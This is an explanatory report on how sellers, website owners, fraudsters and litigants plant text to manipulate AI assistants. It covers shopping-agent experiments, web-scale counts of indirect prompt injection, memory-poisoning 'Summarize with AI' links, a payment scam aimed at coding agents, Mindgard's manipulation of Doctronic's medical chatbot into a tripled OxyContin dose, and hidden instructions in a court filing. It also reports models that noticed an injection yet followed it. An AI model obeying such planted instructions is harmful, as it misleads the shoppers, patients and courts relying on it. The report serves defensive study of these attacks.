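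Allouah and colleagues also tested changes to the seller's text. They showed a second AI model the page and each product's share of sales, and had it rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the individual tests showed no statistically significant change, but a few gains were large, including 23.6 points for one phone cover with Gemini.

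### Where optimisation becomes deception

Marketers can fairly argue that some rewriting helps shoppers. A good product with a vague description is hard to find, and agents overlook real advantages. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better product in 28.7 per cent of trials when that product's only advantage was a rating 0.1 stars higher. Jin and colleagues add that assistants largely repeat the search engine's order, which keeps shoppers from seeing small businesses ranked near the bottom.

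The results for the honest pages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues support this defence. These pages raised the flawed products' presence in the top three by no more than 2.3 points over the sellers' original pages, on the three models for which both were measured. Clear writing did little for products that failed to meet the request, so a platform could allow it without much risk.

Wen and colleagues call a promotion harmful if it raises a product that either breaks a hard requirement or is less useful than the best one available. The second condition is too strict, because a small firm's accurate description would count as harmful if it lifted the second-best purifier from ninth place to third. A fairer test is whether the text would give a careful reader a false belief about the product. False claims, fake independent guides and the invented customer reviews would all count as harmful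 under this test, even if the product is good.

Leaving out a drawback is harder to judge. Advertisers routinely do it, and shoppers expect a seller's page to be one-sided. But an assistant presents its answer as a comparison made for the shopper, with no sign that the missing fact mattered. When the shopper has named a requirement and the seller knows the product fails it, removing that fact from the page looks much more like deception than salesmanship. Commands to the model are easier to condemn because they give the shopper no information.

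Rewriting techniques that are considered legitimate can still be deceptive. Nimase and colleagues class adding statistics, quotations and citations as "white-hat" (legitimate) rewriting, but their automated evaluation did not check whether the additions were true. These three styles raised products' rankings with all four language models but did not help with a separate program that scores how well a text matches a query. This suggests that they made the descriptions more impressive rather than more relevant.

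### What simulated shops leave out

Real sellers must first get their pages into the search results, where position also matters. When Wen and colleagues moved the rewritten page from first to last among the documents given to DeepSeek, the page's success rate fell from 75.9 to 58.4 per cent. Most of the experiments also let only one seller cheat, so they do not test the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

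The mock shop had no detailed product pages and no returns, and its standard shopper had no preferences. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that a model's choice of product does not measure the benefit to the buyer, and that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. A real customer might notice the missing filter before paying, or return the purifier. But he might also never notice, because he can't see whether the purifier is cleaning the air.

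When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales moved between products although nothing in the shop had changed. A seller who has tuned a page to one model may have to start again after the next update, which makes such tuning a less attractive investment than a single experiment suggests.

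## Measurements of hidden instructions on the live web

The shops in these experiments existed only on researchers' computers. Researchers measure how often people plant instructions for AI systems on real websites by searching archives of web pages for telltale wording. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named part of the web, such as shop.example.com, so one website can have several.

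### One host in 87,000

Khodayari and colleagues used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and searched every page for all of them. The search produced 27,860 matches, but a match proves little, because tutorials and code samples about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly by labelling groups of similar ones together, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

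24,834,442 / 285 ≈ 87,000

About one host in 87,000 therefore carried a recognisable injection, or one page in 124,000.

The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, including some that no web page links to. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger total does not show how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only material that matched their phrases. It also includes 1,018 hosts with the same instruction to repeat a fixed text forever. Almost exactly as many hosts used a header called "X-LLM", which suggests that one hosting company or a shared piece of software was responsible, rather than about a thousand operators acting separately.

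Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported its results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the remaining matches. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

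Newer counts from autumn 2026 cover narrower parts of the web. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Headers are short lines of information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. She found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems, but nearly all of these pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites attempted an injection. A week later her company, Signals Corps, published a scan of llms.txt files, in which websites describe their content for AI systems, and found injection attempts in the files of two of 113,457 sites.

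These counts leave out the text of the pages, so they can't show whether injections have become more common overall, but they do make some press coverage look overstated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, published the same week as field reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

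### What the authors of these instructions want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections from all three sources by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows overlap.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
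| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the use of hidden instructions stems from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. An owner who doesn't want an AI company to use their articles may add an instruction that forbids it, or one that spoils the AI's output. Owners also defend their sites by using hidden instructions to expose bots. For example, an owner can put an instruction in a sign-up form for any AI system to include a certain word in its answer, and then use that word to spot applications that a program filled in.

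Reputation manipulation is the category closest to advertising. It includes 1,040 attempts to promote a product or other content, 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Another 542 injections are instructions to cite a page as a source, but 541 of them come from a single host that repeated the same text on 540 pages. Counting pages can therefore make a practice seem more widespread than it is.

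Most of the injections are copied with little or no change. The researchers grouped those that differ only in details such as a name or number into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 per cent of all cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. A filter for a few dozen templates would therefore catch most of the injections in this collection, although an author could get past it by rewording the text.

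Site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the injections in the main crawl on their own sites, and intruders were rarely responsible. Businesses and individuals posting on someone else's platform, for example to advertise a job, placed 17.6 per cent, and people writing comments placed 1.8 per cent. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but job boards and shops had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. An assistant that compares products or job candidates is therefore more likely to encounter an injection than the average for the whole web suggests.

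Google and Andrews found a similar mixture. Google found many harmless pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone, and a trap that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Andrews classed 22 of her 30 sites as pranks.

Many injections stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection. Their persistence is weak evidence that injections are profitable, because hidden text takes no effort to leave in place and its author may have forgotten it.

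### Where the text sits on the page

About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to people viewing the page. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, programmers' comments and data meant for search engines. Others were in the page's ordinary content but were written in tiny letters, matched the background colour or lay underneath another element. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found 236 visible injections in ordinary content and 2,703 concealed ones. Roughly a third of the injections in ordinary content had disappeared since the crawl.

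By contrast, *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the most common method was plain visible text, at 37.8 per cent. Headers explain part of the difference, since Unit 42 did not list them among its methods. They can't explain all of it, because concealed text was also far more common than visible text in the ordinary content that Khodayari and colleagues examined. Unit 42 also drew its cases from its own security monitoring, which probably covers different sites from a general crawl.

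Visible text can be enough for an attack. In one of Unit 42's examples, a site impersonating a betting company used its footer, which few visitors would read, to recommend itself to AI systems.

### Promotions planted in an assistant's memory

The clearest field evidence of manipulation for profit comes from links in emails. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one was a security vendor.

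The method works because most major assistants accept a link that opens a conversation with a prompt already filled in, and many store information between conversations. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicks it gets a summary, but the prompt also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks for advice on the same subject.

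A prompt that arrives through the link looks like the user's own request, whereas a command on a web page has to pass for an instruction from somebody with authority. A defence that marks web pages as untrusted data would not catch this attack. The user can delete the saved entry in the assistant's settings, but first has to suspect that it exists.

Several of the prompts concerned health or money. One health service wanted assistants to remember it as a source of expertise, and a financial blog wanted to be the preferred source on cryptocurrency. The most aggressive prompts were written to save complete advertising copy in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that create the buttons, so a marketing department can use the method without understanding it. The tools' makers promote them as a way to get a company into AI systems' memory.

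Microsoft counted 50 different texts, but did not report how many people clicked on the links, how many memories changed, or whether anyone received worse advice. It observed that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a small business that collapses after investing its reserves in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

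Two laboratory studies from November 2026 address the missing steps. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether models would save a preference for short answers that omit warnings when it was hidden in an article, a forwarded newsletter, a search result or shared meeting notes. Gemini saved the preference in 94 to 97 per cent of trials, DeepSeek in all of them, and Claude Haiku in at most 10 per cent. GLM's rate ranged from 3 per cent for the newsletter to 56 per cent for the article. Whether a planted preference is saved evidently depends heavily on the assistant, which fits Microsoft's observation.

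*MemHarmBench* (2026) measured whether agents act on a planted rule in a later session. In about 56 per cent of eligible trials, the agent followed the rule, completed its task and did nothing else that looked abnormal, so users would have had little reason for suspicion. Rules that suited the agent's task were more likely to enter its memory and to influence it later. A request to trust a certain health website, for example, suits an assistant that answers health questions. Neither study tested the pre-filled links, which might work better because the text appears to come from the user.

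### Fake advertisements and payment scams

Some injections come from fraudsters. Unit 42 found one on a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text instructed any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts, concealed or encoded in different ways, so that one might survive if a filter removed the others. This took far more effort than copying a standard line. Platforms use these AI checks to keep scams away from their users, so getting past them would have been worth money.

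Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but its researchers write in the same report that they know of no confirmed success against a working system of this kind. They saw an attempt, and nobody outside the advertising platform can tell how the reviewing system handled it.

Other pages in the report tried to make agents buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a payment account. A spa in Costa Rica used hidden text to get favourable reviews from AI systems. The most common aim, however, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5 per cent.

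In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in July 2026, the security company Zscaler describes a payment scam aimed at programmers' AI agents. The attacker built a website that looked like a software library's documentation. An agent searching for help with an error would read there that it had to buy a $3 licence key. The attacker repeated this false explanation in hidden text and in the structured data that search engines use. The visible page also offered the key to human visitors, so the scam did not depend on AI.

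Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

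Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place in its own test environment. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, though none for the small amount that the website requested. The wallet therefore shows no clear sign that the attack worked outside Zscaler's tests, but it wouldn't record payments by card. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits.

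Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Signals Corps all sell protection against this threat, so they have an interest in making it look serious, and the first two advertise their products in their reports. The pages they found are still real, but this is a reason to separate the observations from the headlines. The reports also overlap. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's list also appears in Zscaler's, as one of ten sites linked to one account, so adding up the vendors' cases would count some attackers twice.

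### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases misses new wording, most other languages, encoded text and instructions inside images, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their phrases mostly describe attempts to override a model's instructions, so the search would probably miss a polite request to remember a company. Microsoft's 50 prompts show that such requests exist.

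Almost any search of this kind would miss the misleading product pages that Wen and colleagues tested, because a page that omits a drawback or is disguised as an independent buyer's guide contains no command. A researcher would have to know the product to recognise that such a page is misleading.

Public archives also omit content behind a login, including most social media. This is a serious gap for medicine because referral letters, scans and patient records never appear in a web crawl. The low rate on public websites is therefore not evidence that the documents a hospital receives are free of hidden instructions.

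A website can also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows an archive. Andrews found 139 sites with a header recording whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them classified the archive's crawler as one. She doesn't accuse these sites of hiding anything, but a server that recognises bots could easily send injections only to the agents it wants to influence.

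To show that an injection worked, researchers would need records of which pages an assistant read, what it answered and what the user then did. None of these field studies had such records, which the companies that run assistants are in the best position to keep.

### Why laboratory attacks succeed more often

Khodayari and colleagues tested what models do with real injections. They chose 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, which makes

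100 injections × 13 models × 4 forms = 5,200 trials

The first form was the page stripped down to plain text. The second kept the HTML, the code that defines a page's structure. The third was the complete response with its headers, and the fourth was a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. Models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text, 1.1 per cent with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2 per cent with the complete response. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8 per cent.

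Structure seems to help because it shows the model that text is a comment or that visitors can't see it. However, part of the apparent benefit comes from trials that ended in an error. Many full pages were too long for some of the models, and about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the complete-response trials failed. Excluding these would raise the success rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent, respectively. The true correction may be larger, since the small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the easiest to mislead.

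In six trials, the model flagged the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The table compares these rates with others. Andrews cites the figure for Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, from tests by its maker, Anthropic. The rate was 23.6 per cent without the agent's added protections.

| Attack | What counted as success | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for a patient's complaint (Lee, Jun and colleagues) | Chatbot recommends the attacker's treatment | 94 |
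| Misleading product pages (Wen and colleagues) | Flawed product reaches the top three | 73–91 |
| Bare command on a product page, two models (Wen and colleagues) | Flawed product reaches the top three | 19–22 |
| Live payment scam, 26 models (Zscaler) | Agent pays | 15 |
| Anthropic's attacks on Claude for Chrome, with protections | Attack achieves its aim | 11 |
| Live injections, plain text, small models (Khodayari and colleagues) | Model obeys the injection | 8 |
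| Live injections, page structure kept (Khodayari and colleagues) | Model obeys the injection | 0.2–1.1 |

The models and tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't show exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap. The wording of the attacks probably explains much of it. Ninety-nine per cent of the live injections simply order the model to do something else, and Unit 42 notes that developers now train models to resist such orders. A bare command was also the weakest technique against most of the models in the shopping experiment, where slanted evidence did much better. Keyword searches find commands but miss slanted evidence, so the field rates mostly reflect crude attacks.

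Laboratory attacks also fit the user's task better than attacks found on the live web. A patient who asks for a treatment expects the model to name one, so an attacker only has to change which one it names. An instruction to print random numbers does not belong in a summary, so a model can easily tell that something is wrong. The scam Zscaler reported falls between these extremes because its creator wrote it for a particular task, in which a programmer's agent might plausibly need a licence key.

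Researchers can also make sure that their text reaches the model, as Lee, Jun and colleagues did by putting theirs directly into the patient's message. But about half of the live injections sit in headers, which many programs discard before a model sees the page. If the 100 test injections included some of these, the plain-text version would have omitted them, and the models would have been counted as resisting instructions they never received.

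Hidden instructions that reach a model still need some authority to take effect. When Andrews tested her own headers on three Claude models, the models read them but did not act on them. Once the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. A developer who writes such a prompt for convenience removes much of the protection that the low field rates suggest.

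Experimenters also learn from their failures. The automated attacker that Chen and colleagues used against medical agents had up to ten rounds to improve each attempt. A website owner who pastes in a common template usually never finds out whether any model followed it, and has no reason to improve it if it was meant as a joke.

For an assistant that reads a random page as plain text, the chance of finding an injection and following it is roughly

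1/124,000 × 0.039 ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

and most of those accidents would produce gibberish rather than a sale. This average is little comfort to someone whose search leads straight to an attacker's page. A seller can also do well on a low success rate. If assistants read his page 1,000 times and his hidden text works in 3.9 per cent of cases, he gets 39 slanted answers for a line that cost him nothing.

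According to Google, the live attacks are crude because attackers weigh costs against benefits, and until recently a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers use agents to do the work.

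## Case reports from health care

Court papers and regulators' files cover far fewer cases than a search of web pages, but they can show who paid for a manipulation, what the payer hoped to gain and sometimes what doctors did as a result. The best-documented case in health care did not involve an outside attacker.

### Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free health-records software. Tens of thousands of doctors used it, during millions of patient visits a month. The company earned part of its income by building clinical decision support alerts for drug companies. In January 2020 it admitted taking a kickback from an opioid maker for one set of these alerts. The details are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which is much stronger evidence than an accusation because Practice Fusion accepted it as true in return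 for a deferred prosecution.

The drug maker sold extended-release opioids, which act for many hours and carry a higher risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Doctors had become wary of addiction and were prescribing fewer opioids at lower doses. The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped the idea and designed one to increase sales. Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the tool would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. One employee told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal"; they would explain the return on investment to the client in person. The staff also offered a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

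The contract took effect in March 2016, and the drug maker's marketing department paid:

$144,600 for an analysis of past data + $815,100 for the alerts = $959,700

In the same contract, the companies agreed to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the drug maker's products. Meanwhile, the drug maker's director of online marketing reviewed drafts of the alerts and proposed changes that would make prescriptions more likely. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved a version that included extended-release opioids as a treatment.

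The finished program worked in three steps:

1. An alert encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. A third alert told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options.

The menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and referral to a specialist. Staff at both companies had read new guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release drugs if they did use opioids, but they left this advice out. Every option on the menu was a real treatment, so the alerts misled doctors mainly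 by omission, like the product pages that hid a drawback in the shopping experiments.

The alerts ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared at least about 230 million times. In the first five months, they reached 97,000 health care providers during visits by 7.5 million patients. Providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because doctors who treat many patients in pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. However, Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions.

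The number of extra opioid prescriptions is unknown. Laine and Doctor (2020) report that the alert led doctors to start more than 700,000 pain treatment plans in 2016 and 2017, and that 20 to 33 per cent of these involved opioids. That is roughly 140,000 to 231,000 opioid plans, but some of these patients would have received opioids anyway.

In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed the drug maker that only 39 per cent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the worst result of any treatment it compared. One of the drug maker's lawyers considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

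The Justice Department did not name the drug maker in January 2020, but an NPR report carried by WYSO (2020) used public documents to identify it as Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin.

### What the $145 million covered

News reports often give the total as the penalty for the opioid alerts, but most of it settled a wider set of claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* lists these payments:

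| Payment | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25.4 million | The opioid alerts |
| Forfeiture | Nearly $1 million | The proceeds of the opioid deal |
| Civil settlements | About $118.6 million | The opioid alerts, thirteen other alert deals with drug companies, and false statements about the software's features |

Practice Fusion admitted only the conduct in the criminal case. The other civil claims remain allegations.

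The criminal penalties came to about 27 times the fee. Under the simple profit formula for attackers given earlier, and ignoring all other costs, a deal like this would still pay if the chance of punishment were below

$959,700 / $26.4 million ≈ 3.6 per cent

This was the first criminal case against a vendor of health-records software, so the people who arranged the deal may well have thought the risk was lower than that.

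Practice Fusion's alerts were conventional decision support that followed fixed, human-written rules, such as the threshold of two pain scores of 4 or more, rather than a model trained on data. The case still matters for AI because the software's owner rigged the alerts. Stronger passwords, a filter for hidden instructions or a classifier that resists altered images would not have prevented this.

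An owner could rig a language model in the same way, and doctors would find it harder to notice. Any doctor could have compared Practice Fusion's menu with the official guidance. A language model words each answer differently, so a modest bias towards one drug might be visible only to somebody who analysed thousands of answers. The experiment by Yang, Jin and colleagues showed that malicious instructions in the prompt can be enough to change what a model recommends.

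### Doctronic's chatbot

In the second case, outside researchers attacked a language model. Doctronic, a New York company, runs an online clinic and a public medical chatbot. It has an agreement with Utah, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask a Doctronic system to renew certain prescriptions. The system confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health and looks up the original prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then propose a renewal or pass the request to a doctor.

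Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, tested Doctronic's public chatbot that same month. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, published in March, the researchers fed the chatbot invented regulatory updates. It then gave the standard dose of OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level for most adults. It also accepted a claim that the authorities had suspended Covid-19 vaccines. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* adds that the chatbot wrote the tripled dose into a clinical note of the kind it forwards to a human doctor.

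Mindgard says it alerted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and two days later received an automated message saying the issue was resolved. The researchers replied that the flaws were still there, and the company closed the case again.

Doctronic's main reply was that the chatbot's text cannot authorise a prescription. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, told Axios that the company excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or note. Outside Utah, a doctor reviews every prescription. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle said that the Utah system identifies the drug from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It works from a fixed list of about 190 drugs. Utah's AI office agreed that the test did not reflect the system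 in the pilot, and said it had known about this type of risk and planned for it.

If the pilot works as Pavelle describes, a patient who talks the chatbot into recommending OxyContin will not get the pills. The protection comes from limiting what the system is allowed to do, so it does not depend on the model resisting manipulation. Mindgard's researchers never had access to the Utah system, so their test cannot show that this protection fails. Pavelle's statement that the same attempts would fail there is not based on a published test either. For the public chatbot, safety depends on whether the doctor who reads the note notices the dose, which Mindgard did not measure.

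The limits also reduce the motive for an attack. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", cholesterol drugs typical of the list. He is probably right about statins, but the original list also included butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming and is used in some headache medicines. The state has since removed it.

A patient who wants a renewal the system should refuse can also lie about side effects, which is easier than prompt injection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy database records which drugs a patient collected but not laboratory results, recent diagnoses or a doctor's suspicion that the patient is passing drugs on. Access to the full medical record would make false answers easier to catch. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, but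 did not want to require it because many people have no regular doctor.

The Practice Fusion case suggests a different risk, that a drug manufacturer might pay the owner of a renewal system to be lenient with one product. Practice Fusion's sales staff put a value on keeping patients on the drug maker's products for longer, and a renewal system directly affects how long patients stay on a drug. There is no sign that anyone has made such a payment in Utah, but the pilot's main human check would be a poor defence against it, because Doctronic employs the doctors who review the renewals.

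### The medical board's objection

Alan Smith, chairman of the Utah medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, has said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, made the dispute widely known in July 2026. It dates the letter to March, but the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dates it to 20 April.

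The board members worried mainly that the system would renew drugs without enough medical oversight and miss side effects or interactions. Manipulation was not their central complaint, although they also warned against letting financial motives override the duty to protect patients. The state replied that it had no financial interest in any company, which answers the concern about its own motives but not about the company's.

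The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In the second phase, doctors would review renewals soon after the system issued them, and in the third they would check only a random sample. In May, the AI office proposed removing the heart drug flecainide from the list, which the state later did. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied any liability for medical malpractice.

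About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the system and the reviewing doctors disagreed, the risk to the patient was at most "minor-to-moderate". The office also considered Mindgard's findings and concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because an attacker is not a typical user, this conclusion only partly answers the question Mindgard raised.

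The test for moving to the second phase has the same gap. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals in total. Under the revised agreement, it must complete 250 for each group of drugs, meet safety benchmarks and obtain the office's approval. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Most of the patients also have no reason to deceive the system, so their renewals provide little evidence of how it would handle those who do.

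### Prescriptions for new patients

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system issues first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its three stages:

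| Stage | Patients | Doctor's role |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Second | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Third | Not stated | Reviews a sample every week |

The change between the first and second stages matters most for manipulation. A doctor who approves prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one, but a doctor who reads them a day later may only be able to tell the patient to stop using the cream. An attack that works once could work many times before the weekly sample includes it.

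Nolla Health has kept the possible damage small. Its system chooses among approved treatments using photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it cannot prescribe pills. It must also turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone could still submit another person's photograph to obtain tretinoin, an approved cream that many people use against wrinkles. That fraud would be minor and inexpensive, and would require no knowledge of AI.

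The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Like Doctronic's figures, this rate measures performance on ordinary cases. The state now plans to have independent auditors stress-test the safeguards of such pilots, which could show how well they work beyond ordinary cases.

Doctronic's first term also ran out in October 2026, and the state would have to approve any extension.

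### Billing

Payment claims are a more obvious source of profit than acne cream, and providers can now use AI to prepare them. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, lists help with billing codes and paperwork among the benefits already available to clinicians.

Such a tool can raise a clinic's income without deceiving anyone. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month and receives $100 for a simple visit and $150 for a complex one. After it installs the software, the share of visits billed as complex rises from 40 to 50 per cent, which brings in

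100 visits × $50 = $5,000 a month

These figures are invented. The extra claims are correct if the doctors had always done the complex work but forgotten to write it down, and false if the software adds examinations that never took place. The clinic's billing totals are the same either way, so an auditor would have to compare the notes with what happened during the visits.

Proving that a clinic had deliberately deceived an insurer's model would be even harder. An investigator would need evidence that somebody chose a phrase or an image for its effect on the model rather than because it described the patient. Neither the Practice Fusion papers nor Utah's reports contain an example of such deception. Finlayson found trial and error with billing codes in 2019, but that practice need not involve a false claim or a learned model.

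The civil case against Practice Fusion shows how a vendor could make its customers' claims false without their knowledge. The government alleged that the company had concealed missing features to get its software certified. Doctors who used the software then wrongly told federal programmes that they qualified for incentive payments. A doctor who relies on AI to choose billing codes could also submit false claims unknowingly if the vendor had set the AI to favour expensive codes.

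### Confirmed harm to patients

None of these records contains a confirmed case of a patient harmed by an attack on a clinical AI model. Practice Fusion's alerts probably harmed some patients, because they reached many people and the drugs were addictive, but the court papers identify no individual, and the alerts were not an AI model. Mindgard's researchers manipulated a real medical chatbot, but neither they nor Doctronic reported that any patient had received the tripled dose. The records cover only one company's alerts and one state's pilots, so cases may have occurred elsewhere.

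Such a case would be difficult to confirm because an investigator would have to show that somebody had tampered with the model's input, that the tampering changed its answer, that a doctor or patient acted on the answer, and that this harmed the patient. Utah requires companies in its newer treatment pilots to report severe adverse events within 24 hours, but a report of a wrong dose does not establish why the dose was wrong. A doctor would normally suspect a mistake, and only the stored conversation or document could show that someone had tampered with the input.

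## Case reports from courts, hiring, finance and stolen AI accounts

Courts keep every document the parties file, so tampering in a lawsuit is easier to prove than tampering in a patient's conversation with a chatbot.

### Hidden text in court filings

In October 2025 a man without a lawyer sued the New York Bariatric Group, a company that treats obesity, in a Connecticut state court for privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. He later asked for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded as the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. According to the judge's account, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the man filed another motion for default on 24 July 2026. It contained extra text in tiny white type instructing any AI system reading the motion to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's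 refusal.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader was reading the file on paper when he noticed unusual gaps left by the white text. He ordered the man to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. The man then hid more text, including a link to a cartoon clip, but these later messages were jokes and contained no instructions for AI.

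*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, by the lawyer Berman (2026), quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The man claimed he was auditing the court to find out whether anybody read his filings, but Spader did not believe him. Connecticut's court rule on AI requires people to check what their own AI tools produce, but does not cover tampering with what somebody else's tool reads. Spader therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side cannot see or answer. As a penalty, he barred the man from filing electronically but let the lawsuit continue on paper.

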